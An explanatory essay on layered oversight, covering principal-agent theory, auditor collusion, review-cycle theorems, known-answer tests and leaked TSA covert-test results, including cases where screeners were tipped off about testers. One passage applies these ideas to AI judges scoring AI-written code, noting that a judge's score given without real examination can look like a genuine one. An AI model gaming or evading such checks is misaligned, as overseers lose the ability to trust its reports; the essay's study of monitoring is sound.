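# Who monitors the monitor? Layered oversight in institutions and in AI evaluation

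## What is the problem of monitoring the monitor?

The problem of monitoring the monitor arises when someone who cannot see what an agent is doing asks a third party to check, because the third party's work is usually just as hard to see. Shareholders who cannot follow what managers do with their money rely on an auditor, and must then either trust that the auditor was diligent or ask someone else to check. The question is known by the Latin phrase *quis custodiet ipsos custodes* ("who will guard the guards themselves?"), and the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz raised it again in 1972 about the supervisors of work teams. Governments and companies often respond by adding another layer of checking, but it is far from obvious what the extra layer does.

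### A factory and the layers above it

A hypothetical factory burns coal at the edge of a town. It is permitted to emit 100 kilograms of sulphur dioxide an hour. It has a scrubber, a device that washes sulphur out of the flue gas. The factory emits about 80 kilograms an hour with the scrubber on and 200 with it off, but turning it off saves the running cost. The townspeople cannot measure what leaves the stack, so the law requires an auditor to visit, put a probe in the stack and report a figure. An inspectorate reviews the auditor, and a ministry oversees the inspectorate.

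The townspeople are the *principal*, the party that others act for but that cannot fully observe them. The factory is the *agent*, the party that does the work and knows more about it. Calling the factory an agent can sound odd, since nobody in the town hired it. The economist Kenneth Arrow (1984) acknowledged this in *The Economics of Agency* but kept the term because the structure is the same as between patient and physician or stockholders and management, where one party chooses an action that affects the welfare of both.

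This becomes a problem because the principal cannot observe the action directly and the action only partly determines the outcome. If the action fully determined the outcome, the town could infer the action from the air quality. But a strong wind can clear the air around a dirty factory, and on a still day smoke from the town's stoves can foul the air around a clean one. The factory picks an action *a*, and the town sees an outcome *x*, a random variable whose distribution depends on *a*. The town has to guess *a* from *x*.

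Whether the scrubber runs at night is a *hidden action*. CORE Econ's textbook unit *Market successes and failures* also applies the term to actions that a court cannot verify, so it would still apply if a neighbour noticed yellow smoke at three in the morning but could not prove what they saw. *Hidden information* is something the agent knows and the principal does not. Without it, the principal may watch every move the agent makes and still be unable to tell whether it was the right one. Suppose the factory's engineers know that a cheap change of fuel would bring emissions down to 40. They have good reason not to say so, because next year's permit might then set the limit at 40. Arrow describes production units in planned economies similarly concealing how much they could produce to get easier targets. Much of the literature calls the two problems moral hazard and adverse selection, insurance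 terms that Arrow thought fitted only special cases.

A *monitor* is anyone engaged to observe the agent and report. In Arrow's model, monitoring gives the principal an observation, *y*, in addition to the outcome, *x*. If *y* carries any information about the agent's action, *a*, that *x* lacks, the principal can always do better by making the agent's reward depend on both. This is the basic case for having auditors. In one version that Arrow discusses, *y* = *a* + *u*, where *u* is random error that averages out to zero, as it would with a decent thermometer. The error in an auditor's report may not average out to zero, because a person chooses which figure to write down and may be tired or frightened of losing a client.

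The town wants clean air, and *y* is only a number about the air. The *intended outcome* is what the principal wants, here emissions low enough that people nearby can breathe the air. The *measure* is what people use in place of that outcome when they make a decision, here the "80" in the auditor's report. Even if the auditor reports honestly, the 80 describes only one stack over a few hours. A factory that lowers the figure without making the improvement it is supposed to show is *gaming* the measure. Campbell's law holds that this sort of corruption gets worse the more heavily decisions rely on the indicator.

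### The monitor as an agent

The auditor has hidden actions too. Climbing the stack, calibrating the probe and waiting until the furnace is at full load are tedious, and nobody else is there to see whether the auditor does them. Afterwards, only the auditor knows what the probe read, and could misreport it to the inspectorate. Effort and honesty are therefore separate problems, and a payment scheme that deals with one can easily make the other worse.

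*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) illustrates this with a restaurant. Ann, the owner, is too busy to count the till each night, so she hires Bob to count it and tell her whether it matches the bills. If she pays a bonus for every mismatch, Bob reports mismatches without counting, and if she pays it for every match, he reports matches. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count either. Airport screeners are in Bob's position, since only they know whether they are studying the suitcase on the screen or daydreaming. So is the factory's auditor, who will report violations without checking if paid a bonus for each one, and will sit in the van and write "80" if paid a flat fee.

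Worse, the factory may offer the monitor a share of what it saves by leaving the scrubber off. *Collusion* is an agreement, open or tacit, by which monitor and agent both gain from a false report. It need not involve a cash bribe. If a manager lets an auditor expect to be rehired next year in return for agreeable figures, the two have a tacit agreement.

The economist Dilip Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, describes how the need to monitor supervisors builds up the management of large firms. Owners who lack the time or expertise to watch the workers hire supervisors to do it. The supervisors need a motive to supervise, so they need supervision themselves, and a hierarchy of supervisors grows. The owners' original difficulty remains, because the same lack of time and expertise leaves them unable to judge how well the supervisors do their job.

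If hidden work is unreliable until someone checks it, and checking is itself hidden work, then every checker needs a checker. The chain seems either to never end or to stop at someone nobody checks, which in the factory's case is the ministry. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Leonid Hurwicz (2007) called this an infinite regress of guardians and noted that an infinite number of guardians is not usually available. Having each guardian watch several others does not obviously help, since they might run out of capacity. Hurwicz still thought enforcement was possible, because voters, or guards who watch one another in a circle, could end the regress.

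### Juvenal and Plato

Hurwicz contrasted two ancient views. The pessimistic one comes from the Roman satirist Juvenal, whose sixth satire is a long tirade against wives. When friends advise a husband to lock up his wife, Juvenal asks who will guard the guards, since a shrewd wife will seduce them first. In another surviving version of the passage, the guards accept sex in return for their silence, so they cannot report the wife without exposing themselves. Scholars still argue over which lines are really Juvenal's, but this version is more interesting for people who design audits, because an auditor who has signed one false report is in much the same position when the next one comes up.

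Plato is the optimist. In the *Republic*, written about half a millennium earlier, Socrates says that the guardians of the ideal city must not get drunk, and his companion Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. Hurwicz takes this to mean that a city should be able to trust its rulers to behave.

That is a fair reading of the line, but the line is a passing remark about drink, and Plato is much warier in the pages that follow. He has Socrates propose that the city watch its future rulers from childhood, set them tasks in which they might forget their duty or be talked out of it, expose them to pain, fear and pleasure, and reject those who fail. The guardians who remain may own nothing beyond necessities. They eat at a common table, receive a stipend that leaves no surplus at the end of the year, and live in houses that anyone may enter. Socrates still worries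 that they might turn on the citizens, as sheepdogs can turn on the flock. When Glaucon insists that the guardians' education has surely been good enough to prevent this, Socrates declines to affirm that it has.

Plato's guardians can do without a guard because the city has checked them extensively beforehand and removed most of what they could gain from corruption. In modern terms, the childhood tests address hidden information about a candidate's character, and the ban on property weakens the motive for hidden action. Somebody still has to run the tests, and Glaucon, who found the idea of a guard over guardians absurd, agrees a little later that the city will need a permanent overseer to maintain its system of education. Real audit regimes draw on both traditions by licensing auditors, teaching them ethics, and then inspecting them. Hurwicz sees nothing absurd in overseeing today's leaders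 and officials, who already get plenty of oversight. He asks how effective that oversight is, or even can be.

### Blind spots and two ways of checking

How effective monitoring can be depends first on what each monitor can tell apart. A *blind spot* is a set of cases that differ in outcome but look the same to a given monitor. Let *s* be everything happening at the factory and *m*(*s*) be what the monitor sees of it. Two situations *s* and *s′* fall in the same blind spot if *m*(*s*) = *m*(*s′*) although the air is clean in one and dirty in the other. If the auditor gives a week's notice and visits for two hours, a factory that runs its scrubber all year and one that runs it only for those two hours will both get an 80. Even an honest and diligent auditor could not tell the two factories apart in that time.

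The inspectorate has its own blind spots, which depend on how it checks the auditor. It can read the auditor's files and reports (*paper review*), or it can observe the underlying activity again, independently of the report (*fresh measurement*).

Paper review can be fairly thorough. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires many power plants to keep continuous monitors in their stacks and submit the data. According to EPA (2023), its software runs thousands of electronic checks on each submission, looking for arithmetic errors, missing test results and inconsistencies, such as a unit that has a continuous monitor but reports data from an alternative method. EPA's *Part 75 Field Audit Manual* (2003) adds steps for a human reviewer, who charts the hourly emissions and looks for abrupt jumps or a constant rate, presumably because a real furnace's emissions fluctuate and a constant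 reading suggests a stuck instrument. The reviewer also reads the paper reports of accuracy tests, especially documentation that the software cannot check.

A reviewer who sees only the paperwork cannot detect consistent fabrications or things the auditor honestly missed. Suppose one auditor climbs the stack and records readings of 78, 81 and 80, while another stays in the van, writes down the same numbers and attaches a calibration certificate. The two files are identical, so additional reviewers could not tell them apart either.

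To take fresh measurements, the inspectorate would send its own team with its own probe, preferably without warning. The two methods mix in practice. EPA's audit guidance distinguishes desk audits, which rely on documents, photographs and standard questions, from field audits, in which staff inspect the equipment on site, review records and watch performance tests. Watching someone else's test falls between the two methods, because the inspector learns that the test took place but still trusts the tester's instrument.

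The table sets out what each method would turn up at the factory.

| What is wrong | The inspectorate reads the auditor's file | The inspectorate measures the stack itself |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor averaged the readings wrongly | Finds it | Finds a discrepancy if the slip is large |
| The auditor skipped the calibration and left the record blank | Finds it | Misses it if the reading came out right anyway |
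| The auditor invented a plausible 80 and the truth is 200 | Misses it | Finds it |
| The auditor's probe reads low and the paperwork is in order | Misses it | Finds it if its own probe is sound |
| The factory runs the scrubber only when it expects visitors | Misses it | Misses it if it gives notice |
| Gas escapes through a second stack that is on nobody's list | Misses it | Misses it unless the team looks beyond the listed stack |

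If a second reading is 190 and the auditor's was 80, the auditor may have lied, the probe may have been faulty, or the factory may have changed its coal between the readings. The quickest way to find out is often to go back to the file. A fresh measurement is also not always as independent as it looks. Tests of a plant's monitor depend on bottled reference gas of known composition, and if the label on the bottle is wrong, the error passes into every reading that relies on it, including both the auditor's and the inspector's. EPA requires plants to use gas from vendors who are subject to periodic audits, so the checks cover the supply of reference gas as well as the people who take the readings.

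### Where the layers lead

Suppose everyone in the chain responds to what the party above can see. The ministry receives a yearly table with the share of factories within their limits and the share of audit files that are complete. If things go well, the inspectorate makes it risky to report a false 80, so the auditor measures properly and the factory runs its scrubber. But the inspectorate might instead learn which files satisfy the ministry, the auditor might learn to produce those files, and the factory might learn which day the auditor comes. People at every level would then have responded to oversight by settling on the easiest arrangement that the ministry cannot distinguish from clean air, with the scrubber mostly off.

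The organization chart is the same in both histories, and the ministry's table could be too. So the question is whether adding layers of checking moves behaviour toward the intended outcome or toward whatever the top checker fails to see.

The same kind of chain forms when AI systems evaluate one another. Say a company has an AI model write its billing program. An *AI judge*, a model used to score or compare the outputs of other models, reads the program and gives it nine out of ten. A second model checks the judge's verdicts, and a human reviews a sample of the results. The company is the principal, a program that bills correctly is the intended outcome, and the score is the measure. A reviewer who reads the judge's explanation is doing paper review, and one who runs the program on last month's invoices is taking a fresh measurement. If the code reads well but gets the tax on refunds wrong,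 everyone who only reads can miss the error. Arrangements in which people or other systems evaluate the evaluators are called *layered evaluation*. The parallel with the factory is loose in one respect, since an AI judge earns no wage and it is unclear how far the ideas of shirking and bribery apply to it. But the reviewer still has the difficulty Ann had with the till, because a score given without a real examination can look exactly like one based on a real examination.

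## Must every monitor have another above it?

The regress of guardians depends on the idea that monitors work reliably only if somebody else checks them. If that is false for even one monitor, the chain can stop there. The economists Alchian and Demsetz thought that a monitor who owns the business can work reliably without being checked by anyone else.

### The monitor who keeps what is left

*Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (Alchian and Demsetz, 1972) starts with two men who lift heavy cargo into trucks together. An employer can tell from the weight loaded by the end of the day how much the pair did, but not how much each man contributed. In such *team production*, what one man's extra effort adds to the output *Z* depends on how hard the other is working. *Z* is therefore not the sum of separate functions of the two men's efforts, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and the cross partial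 derivative ∂²*Z*/∂*X*₁∂*X*₂ is not zero. A wheat farmer has no such problem, because a harvest 10% larger brings in 10% more money at the going price.

Suppose the two men split their takings equally, and one slacks off, costing the pair $20. He loses only $10 but gets all of the extra leisure. Both men therefore slack more than they would if watching were free, and both end up worse off. The team can gain by having someone watch how quickly each man moves to the next crate, how many cigarette breaks he takes, and whether the load tilts toward his side.

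The monitor might shirk too. Rivals could offer to take over the job, but Alchian and Demsetz doubt that this competition is enough to prevent shirking. Outsiders cannot easily tell which teams have a shirker, and a newcomer who wins a place by accepting a smaller share of the rewards has at least as much reason to shirk as the person who left.

Their solution is for the workers to accept agreed payments and the monitor to keep whatever remains, which makes the monitor the *residual claimant*. If lax supervision costs the team $20, the monitor loses $20, so nobody needs to check whether the monitor is attentive. Alchian and Demsetz also give the monitor authority to revise or end the workers' contracts, presumably because detecting a shirker achieves little if the monitor has to keep him on the same terms.

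This ends the regress by making the monitor the principal. Ann would be in this position if she counted the restaurant's till herself, but she doesn't have time.

The arrangement does not carry over to a public inspector, because nobody sells clean air and so there is no residual income that would shrink if the inspector neglected the job. The factory's owner is already a residual claimant, and has as strong a reason to switch the scrubber off as to watch the furnace crew.

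A share of the penalties is perhaps the nearest substitute. *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics* (Braithwaite, 2005) discusses *qui tam* actions, in which a whistle-blower, usually someone senior inside a law-breaking organization, prosecutes it and claims 25% of the penalty. But the bounty grows with the penalty, not with air quality, so a court, which is another monitor, has to guard against trumped-up cases.

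Hired auditors pose a different problem. A company's shareholders are its residual claimants, and an auditor who joined them by taking a share of reported profits would gain by helping to overstate those profits.

The auditor could instead agree to forfeit money if a bad audit came to light, but the stake might have to be enormous. *Fundamental theory of institutions* (Myerson, 2009) models a manager who can gain a private benefit *B* by misbehaving, but this lowers a project's chance of success from *p*H to *p*L. The manager earns a wage *w* if the project succeeds and forfeits assets *A* if it fails. Behaving well is in the manager's interest only if (*p*H − *p*L)(*w* + *A*) ≥ *B*. An auditor might, for example, save $1 million by cutting corners but raise the chance of a ruinous fraud from 1% to 3%. To make careful work worthwhile, a fraud would have to leave the auditor at least $50 million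 worse off ($1 million divided by 0.02), and few individual auditors have that much to lose.

### The game people actually play

Hurwicz asked whether rules can hold when no owner sits at the top. He first argued that an arrangement does not enforce itself just because it is a Nash equilibrium, a claim he sometimes heard from other theorists. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, but Hurwicz replied that this covers only the strategies the rules allow, which he called *legal strategies*. People can also cheat, so the *true game* includes illegal strategies too.

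In the factory's official game, the auditor measures the stack and reports the reading. In the true game, the auditor can also skip the measurement or take a bribe from the factory. For Hurwicz, enforcement succeeds when the consequences in the true game make illegal strategies less attractive than legal ones. He thought it too strict to require this for every player whatever the others do, since even a normally law-abiding person may not find it worthwhile to obey when everyone else is cheating. For example, an auditor who reports honestly to an inspectorate that sells certificates will mostly just lose clients.

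Some enforcement needs no guardian. Hurwicz mentions devices in parking lots that slash the tires of drivers who leave by the wrong exit, and a punishment he attributes to some tribes in Washington state, who left the culprit on an island without a boat. Someone still has to check that the tire-slashing devices work, and Hurwicz considered physical methods perhaps the least important. They seem especially unpromising for audits, because it is hard to think of a physical device that would stop someone from reporting a false number.

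Hurwicz put more weight on *intervenors*, guardians such as honest judges who want the rules kept and have the power, money or standing to discourage misconduct below them. He thought that such people may be rare but do exist, and that well-functioning societies try to appoint them. On his reading, Glaucon assumed that all guardians were like this. Intervenors are hard to identify because a candidate's character is hidden and a corrupt candidate has a strong incentive to look like one. Whoever makes the appointments therefore needs a reliable way to tell the two apart.

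Hurwicz thought enforcement could work without such people. He describes an unnamed agency whose members passed a percentage of their bribes to their supervisors, who passed a percentage on to their own supervisors. Higher judicial officials then set up a sting operation that led to arrests and prosecutions. These officials were unelected, but the operation advanced their careers and protected them from blame for the corruption. Hurwicz thought it reasonable to infer that they acted out of self-interest.

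If so, a finite chain of monitors ended without an incorruptible person at the top, but someone still had to reward the officials. Myerson, in a lecture honouring Hurwicz, argues that only the promise of large future rewards can deter high officials from abusing their power, and that the leader must be credibly committed to providing them. The regress then returns, because we have to ask who makes the leader keep those promises.

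Guimaraes and Sheedy (2017), in *Guarding the guardians*, argue that sharing power lets rulers with nobody above them commit to laws they would otherwise be tempted to break later, because more people then benefit from the existing order and want to defend it. This is a plausible account of why a constitution might survive. It is less reassuring about audits, because people who benefit from an arrangement will defend it whether or not its reports are true.

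Voters are Hurwicz's main choice for the top level. Suppose the police and their supervisors are corrupt, but the supervisors are elected. Citizens can vote the supervisors out, which gives the next ones a reason to make the police behave. The citizens act as third-level guardians even though the police, at the first level, guard them.

This works best when the voters can tell that something is wrong. People may well notice if the police demand bribes, but the factory's emissions are much harder for them to judge. With voters at the top, the chain ends with the principal, as it did with the residual claimant. Yet voters needed monitors because there were things they could not see.

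### Three guards in a circle

Hurwicz also describes an arrangement with no guard at the top. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3. The circle works, he writes, if watching people makes them truthful. That is a large assumption, since it is exactly what Juvenal doubted.

Suppose more cautiously that a guard does his job only when the guard watching him does his. If all three are diligent, each has a diligent watcher and stays diligent. If all three are lazy, none has a reason to change. Either situation can persist under the same arrangement of who watches whom.

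One guard whose behavior is fixed would determine how the others behave. If guard 1 is always diligent, guard 3 has to behave, and then guard 2 does too. A hopelessly corrupt guard 1 will corrupt the other two in the same order. Guard 1's good influence also weakens with each step if watching is imperfect. If a diligent watcher succeeds nine times in ten and a lazy one never does, then with an incorruptible guard 1, guard 3 behaves 90% of the time and guard 2 behaves 81% of the time. In a circle of ten, the last guard would behave only about 39% of the time.

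### Why finite organizations need loops

If everyone in an organization answers to someone, some chains of accountability must form circles. The political scientists Bendor and Swistak (2024) prove this in *On Accountability and Hierarchy* with a simple model. Each member is a point, and an arrow runs from each reviewer to each person they review. Nobody may review themselves, and no group may be entirely unconnected to the rest of the organization.

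*Universal accountability* means that every member has at least one reviewer. A *review cycle* is a chain of reviews that ends where it began, as when A reviews B, B reviews C and C reviews A. Theorem 1 is that every finite organization with universal accountability has a review cycle.

To see why, we can make a list of names in an organization of *n* people, starting with anyone and following each name with someone who reviews that person. If the list reaches a person with no reviewer, universal accountability fails. Otherwise, we can keep extending it, and by the time it has *n* + 1 names, at least one name must appear twice, because there are only *n* people. The names from its first appearance to its second form a review cycle.

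The argument holds only if the organization is finite. With infinitely many officials, official 2 could review official 1, official 3 could review official 2, and so on, so everyone would have a reviewer without any cycle. The other way to avoid a cycle is to exempt someone from review on the grounds that they are perfect. Bendor and Swistak point out that monarchies have done this by making the king answer to God. Glaucon's guardians have a more modest version of the same exemption.

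Making everyone accountable to someone is easy. If the ministry above the factory's inspectorate has no reviewer, it can appoint a panel to review it and review that panel in turn. Everyone then has a reviewer, but the town is no better off. Bendor and Swistak illustrate this with a Roman triumvirate in which Caesar reviews Pompey, Pompey reviews Crassus and Crassus reviews Caesar. They form a circle like Hurwicz's three guards, but here the three can easily collude at everyone else's expense.

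They call such a group an *oligarchy*. It has at least two members but not the whole organization, it reviews everyone else directly or through intermediaries, and no outsider reviews any of its members. It must also be the smallest group that fits this description. If two brothers own a farm, review each other, and employ a supervisor to manage the peasants, the brothers alone are the oligarchy. One person in the brothers' position would be an *autocrat*.

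Theorem 2 is that an organization has neither an autocrat nor an oligarchy if and only if a review cycle links every pair of members. This means one can follow the arrows from any member to any other and back. No group can then be closed to outside review. If some pair has no such cycle, tracing the reviewers upward eventually leads to a person or group that nobody outside can review.

This is much more demanding than giving everyone a reviewer, because people at the bottom must have at least an indirect way to hold those at the top to account. Elections can provide one, and Bendor and Swistak regard this mutual accountability as the essence of democracy. In the factory's town, residents might elect the minister, who oversees the inspectorate, which might fine residents for smoky stoves. That forms one loop, but the theorem also requires a path from the factory back to the ministry, which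 would exist if the factory's owners and workers could vote.

However, a factory that can dismiss its own auditor also forms a review cycle with the auditor, and the hope of being rehired can tempt the auditor to collude. The model represents both a vote against a minister and a client's threat to find a friendlier auditor as arrows, with nothing to distinguish them. Bendor and Swistak acknowledge that they sacrifice detail for generality, since they do not model why one person reviews another or what lies behind the performance under review.

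### Reviewers who know less

Even an honest reviewer may not understand the work. Bendor and Swistak call a review a *Weberian tension*, after the sociologist Max Weber, if the person under review has a specialty that the reviewer lacks. If everyone in an organization has exactly one specialty, a review avoids this tension only when both people have the same one. Since reviews connect the whole organization, it can avoid every tension only if everyone shares a single specialty. If it has both chemists and lawyers, at least one person must review work outside their own field (Theorem 3).

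People with several specialties do not help much. If one person is at the top, Theorem 4 implies that the organization can avoid the tension only if somebody in it has mastered every specialty that anyone else has. Bendor and Swistak allow ten years to reach top expertise in a field, so a leader, whether a dictator or an elected president, can master at most five in a fifty-year career. George Washington's first cabinet had four members, but the US cabinet had 24 when Bendor and Swistak wrote.

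In some organizations, specialists could be reviewed only by others in their field, but Bendor and Swistak prove that this leaves an oligarchy in charge if no single person's knowledge covers everyone else's. The oligarchy includes a top specialist from each field, and specialists from different fields do not answer to one another. Bendor and Swistak compare this to the Japanese army and navy in the Second World War, which had sharply different war aims and never reconciled them. If an organization's specialists fall into *c* distinct classes, with *c* greater than one, an autocracy needs at least *c* − 1 awkward reviews between classes, and a democracy needs at least *c*.

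These counts probably overstate the practical problem. An auditor who can fly a helicopter creates a tension with any reviewer who cannot, even though flying is irrelevant to reading a gas analyser. Bendor and Swistak also distinguish easy tensions, where good information about performance is available, from hard ones. They think the director of a veterans' hospital is easier to review than the Secretary of State. A minister who cannot operate a probe can still notice that one team reported 80 and another 190.

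But someone with the right expertise has to supply those readings, and the minister has to trust them. Bendor and Swistak note that the specialists under review may now be AI agents. A manager who can't read code but has to approve an AI model's billing program is in the minister's position, and can judge the program much better with a set of correct invoices to compare its output against.

### Braithwaite's circle of guardians

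Braithwaite (2006), in *Accountability and Responsibility Through Restorative Justice*, prefers circles to hierarchies for a more practical reason. He thinks that corruption in police departments, and even in whole states, spreads from the top down. If so, the top is the worst place to leave unguarded, and a hierarchy can guard it only by adding another guardian, who may also be corrupt.

In his circle, every guardian can check every other. The members might include audit offices, ombudsmen, courts, ministers, industry bodies and non-governmental organizations. Six guardians have thirty possible lines of checking, compared with six if each watches only one neighbour. This fixes a weakness of Hurwicz's ring, in which one corrupt guardian leaves the next one unwatched.

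Braithwaite's evidence comes mainly from restorative justice, in which offenders, victims, their families and others meet to decide how to repair a harm. He cites Declan Roche's survey of 25 programmes in six countries. Roche concluded that the participants did more to hold one another to account than the prosecutors and courts above them did. For example, a mother can tell the meeting that the police mistreated her son, while a court might never call her as a witness. Roche also found that participants more often stepped in to prevent outcomes that were too harsh, and authorities above them to prevent outcomes that were too lenient. This is a good argument for having both kinds of oversight, as Braithwaite recommends. It is weaker evidence about audit offices and ministries, which mostly know one another's work through documents rather than first-hand.

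Braithwaite proposes widening a circle when it fails. Australian business regulators sometimes met executives who refused to accept responsibility for an offence, so they called another meeting and invited the executives' boss. In one case they had to go up to the chairman of the board, who was ashamed of what the company had done. He fired the chief executive and agreed to generous compensation for the victims. The regulators had kept looking until they found what Hurwicz calls an intervenor.

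Each member of a circle needs enough independence that the others cannot dominate it, and enough capacity to do some checking. Braithwaite accepts that this is harder in poorer countries, where the state, markets and civil society all tend to be weaker. He still thinks the circle is a more useful ideal there than a hierarchy, because people don't have to wait for the state to improve before joining an organization that checks officials.

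The obvious objection is collusion. A ministry that controls the audit office's budget and an audit office that can embarrass the ministry can trade favours, and adding more checks can create more opportunities to do so. Braithwaite worries more about groupthink among people who meet face to face. He wants each group to answer to separate sources of power outside it, which produces a circle made up of smaller circles. That helps only if the larger circle is open to outsiders. Otherwise it is an oligarchy in Bendor and Swistak's sense, however much its members review one another. Rahman's contract for Bob and economists' models of collusion deal with what each party stands to gain, which a list of who checks whom leaves out.

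Monitors who oversee one another in a circle can also be honest but mistaken. If the audit office, the ombudsman and the court all rely on the same mislabelled reference gas, each can review the others' conduct carefully, find nothing improper, and still agree on the wrong figure.

So a monitor does not need another monitor *above* it. The chain can stop at an owner who bears the losses or at someone people have good reason to trust. If everyone must have a reviewer, the chain has to loop. None of these structures guarantees that the reports are accurate. If every reviewer in an organization that satisfies Theorem 2 signed the files without reading them, every arrow would still be in place and the theorem would still hold.

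## What gives a monitor reason to be honest?

Neither a bonus nor flat pay gave Bob a reason to count the till in Ann's restaurant, because only he could find out whether it matched the bills. Rahman proposes that on some nights Ann should know whether the till matches before Bob does.

### Paying for the right answer

Ann sometimes secretly takes money out of the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports a match. Bob cannot tell which kind of night it is unless he counts.

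Suppose Bob earns $30 for a correct report and would give up $5 to avoid counting. If Ann takes money from the till every other night, guessing earns him $15 on average, while counting is worth $25 to him. But Ann would probably rather take money less often. If she does it one night in ten, Bob can skip the count, report a match every night and earn $27 on average. To get him to count, she has to pay him more for correctly reporting missing money than for correctly reporting a match.

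Rahman works out how much more in an example with a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. Each would give up $1 to avoid a day's effort. The owner asks Friday to work with probability 0.9 and to shirk with probability 0.1, without telling Robinson which. Robinson earns 1/0.9 dollars, about $1.11, for reporting that Friday worked when the owner asked him to work, and 1/0.1 dollars, or $10, for reporting that Friday shirked when the owner asked him to shirk. A wrong report earns nothing.

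| What Robinson does | Value of resting | Average pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches Friday and reports what he sees | $0 | 0.9 × $1.11 + 0.1 × $10 = $2 | $2 |
| Rests and always reports "worked" | $1 | 0.9 × $1.11 = $1 | $2 |
| Rests and always reports "shirked" | $1 | 0.1 × $10 = $1 | $2 |

The three totals tie, so Robinson has no reason to prefer watching to napping. Slightly higher pay breaks the tie. If the owner raises both payments by 10%, watching brings in $2.20 and napping only $2.10, because the raise applies to two dollars of pay for watching and one for napping.

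Robinson does not have to watch every day. If the owner sends him to watch one day in five, she can pay Friday $5 on each of those days that Robinson correctly reports that Friday worked. That averages $1 a day, which just covers Friday's effort.

The owner loses a day's work whenever she asks Friday to shirk. Rahman notes that she could avoid this by asking him to do something harmless instead, such as changing the color of his socks, and paying Robinson for noticing. Rarer tests also require larger prizes. If the owner asks Friday to shirk one day in a hundred, the payment for catching it rises to $100, and at one day in a thousand, to $1,000. Rahman acknowledges that real employers may not be able to pay such sums.

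In this example Friday always does what the owner asks, so she ordered every lapse Robinson sees. Real workers also shirk without being told to, and Robinson then loses his pay if he tells the truth, because the owner expected to hear "worked". Suppose Friday shirks on a fifth of the days when he should be working. Robinson should still report what he sees, because he can't tell planted lapses from real ones and reporting a planted one pays so well. But his average pay for watching falls to $1.80, less than the $2 he gets from resting, so the owner has to raise her payments by more than a quarter to keep him watching. She could also investigate the lapses he reports and pay him for the real ones.

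Rahman deliberately makes the owner someone other than the worker, Friday, or the monitor, Robinson. Alchian and Demsetz would have made Robinson the owner, but Rahman objects that Robinson would then pay Friday himself after the work was done, and so would gain by never confirming that Friday had done it.

This also lets Rahman stop the regress of monitors. Robinson may have shortcuts that the owner could never detect, but a shortcut is undetectable in Rahman's sense only if it produces the same pattern of reports as proper watching, whatever Friday does. Such a shortcut catches Friday's shirking just as well, so the owner need not mind it. Any shortcut that would miss shirking must change the reports in some situation, and the owner can create that situation and check what Robinson reports. The argument's weak point is its assumption that she can have Friday do anything he might otherwise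 do by himself. She will not ask him to try a way of shirking that she has not thought of.

### Planted bombs and dropped wallets

A *known-answer test* is a planted case whose true answer the tester knows. Rahman lists many organizations that use these tests. The US Transportation Security Administration superimposes images of bombs on airport screeners' X-ray displays and sends undercover staff through checkpoints with weapons. Police investigators have dropped wallets of marked money near randomly chosen patrol officers to see whether they would hand in the wallets with all the cash. Investigators have also set up fake gambling operations to see whether officers would ask for protection money. Retailers hire mystery shoppers, and airlines have an equivalent called ghost riders. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, mixes images of known quality into the batches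 that people check.

The Mechanical Turk arrangement is probably the closest to Robinson's contract, since a worker who gives every image the same label, whether good or bad, will get some of the known images wrong. Undercover tests at airports usually check only whether screeners miss threats, so a screener who searched every bag by hand would do very well on them while causing long queues.

The best-known results come from the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department. The inspector general's office is independent of TSA's management. The official figures are secret, so the published ones come from leaks. In 2015, ABC News' *Undercover DHS tests find widespread security failures* reported that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests, a detection rate of about 4%. In one test, the tester set off an alarm, but the screeners who patted him down missed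 a fake explosive taped to his back. Two years later, a source told Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, that the failure rate in a new round was above half and that 80% was "in the ballpark", which would put detection at roughly 20%.

Three successes and an anonymous source's rough agreement are not enough evidence to show a fivefold improvement. The rates also come from tests by people who set out to beat the system, so they do not measure how often screeners catch a passenger who forgot about a pocketknife. The inspector general at the time, John Roth, rejected any suggestion that his tests were unrepresentative. In testimony published by the DHS Office of Inspector General (2015), he described consistent results at eight airports of different sizes and found "layers of security simply missing".

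The inspector general reported on the latest round on November 1, 2025. According to WTOP's *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its shoes-on policy* (2026), the main finding was that TSA's scanners could not effectively screen shoes. Earlier that year, TSA had started letting passengers keep their shoes on. WTOP gave no detection rate, and the 2017 estimate appears to be the latest public one.

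Years of covert testing evidently did not make screeners good at catching the testers, though the tests seem to have measured performance well. Bumgardner (2019), in *Identifying, Resolving, and Preventing Vulnerabilities in TSA's Security Operations*, told Congress on behalf of the inspector general's office that its results since 2014 had been consistent with TSA's internal tests. He blamed complacent people, vague procedures, and technology with real limitations. Rahman's contract could help only with complacency, since a bonus cannot help a screener see what the scanner does not show. Bumgardner's office had found in 2014 that TSA had no process for working out why its baggage equipment failed tests, and could not independently check whether the machines were running at the correct detection standard. TSA had spent $540 million on that equipment and $11 million on training since 2009,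 without improving its checked baggage screening.

### How a known-answer test goes wrong

A known-answer test is useful only while the planted case looks like a real one, and people who expect a test have good reason to look for differences. At San Francisco airport, a private screening company used surveillance cameras to follow undercover testers through the terminal and warned its screeners before the testers arrived. According to AviationPros' *Airport screeners alerted to inspectors*, the inspector general concluded that this went on from August 2003 until May 2004, when TSA and the company ordered it stopped.

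In April 2006 a TSA office sent an email to about 388 of the agency's staff with the subject line "Notice of Possible Security Test". The email described two testers who carried fake IDs and boarding passes with altered dates, and said that one woman's ID plainly showed someone else. The inspector general's team had tested three of 14 airports by then. A senior official recalled the email within 14 minutes, but at least 187 people received it, including four at airports still to be tested. Nobody at TSA told the testers, who could have changed their methods. TSA replied that airport police had spread the word first and that its duty officer had suspected impostors. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009) reasonably rejects this explanation because TSA never alerted law enforcement to the supposed impostors.

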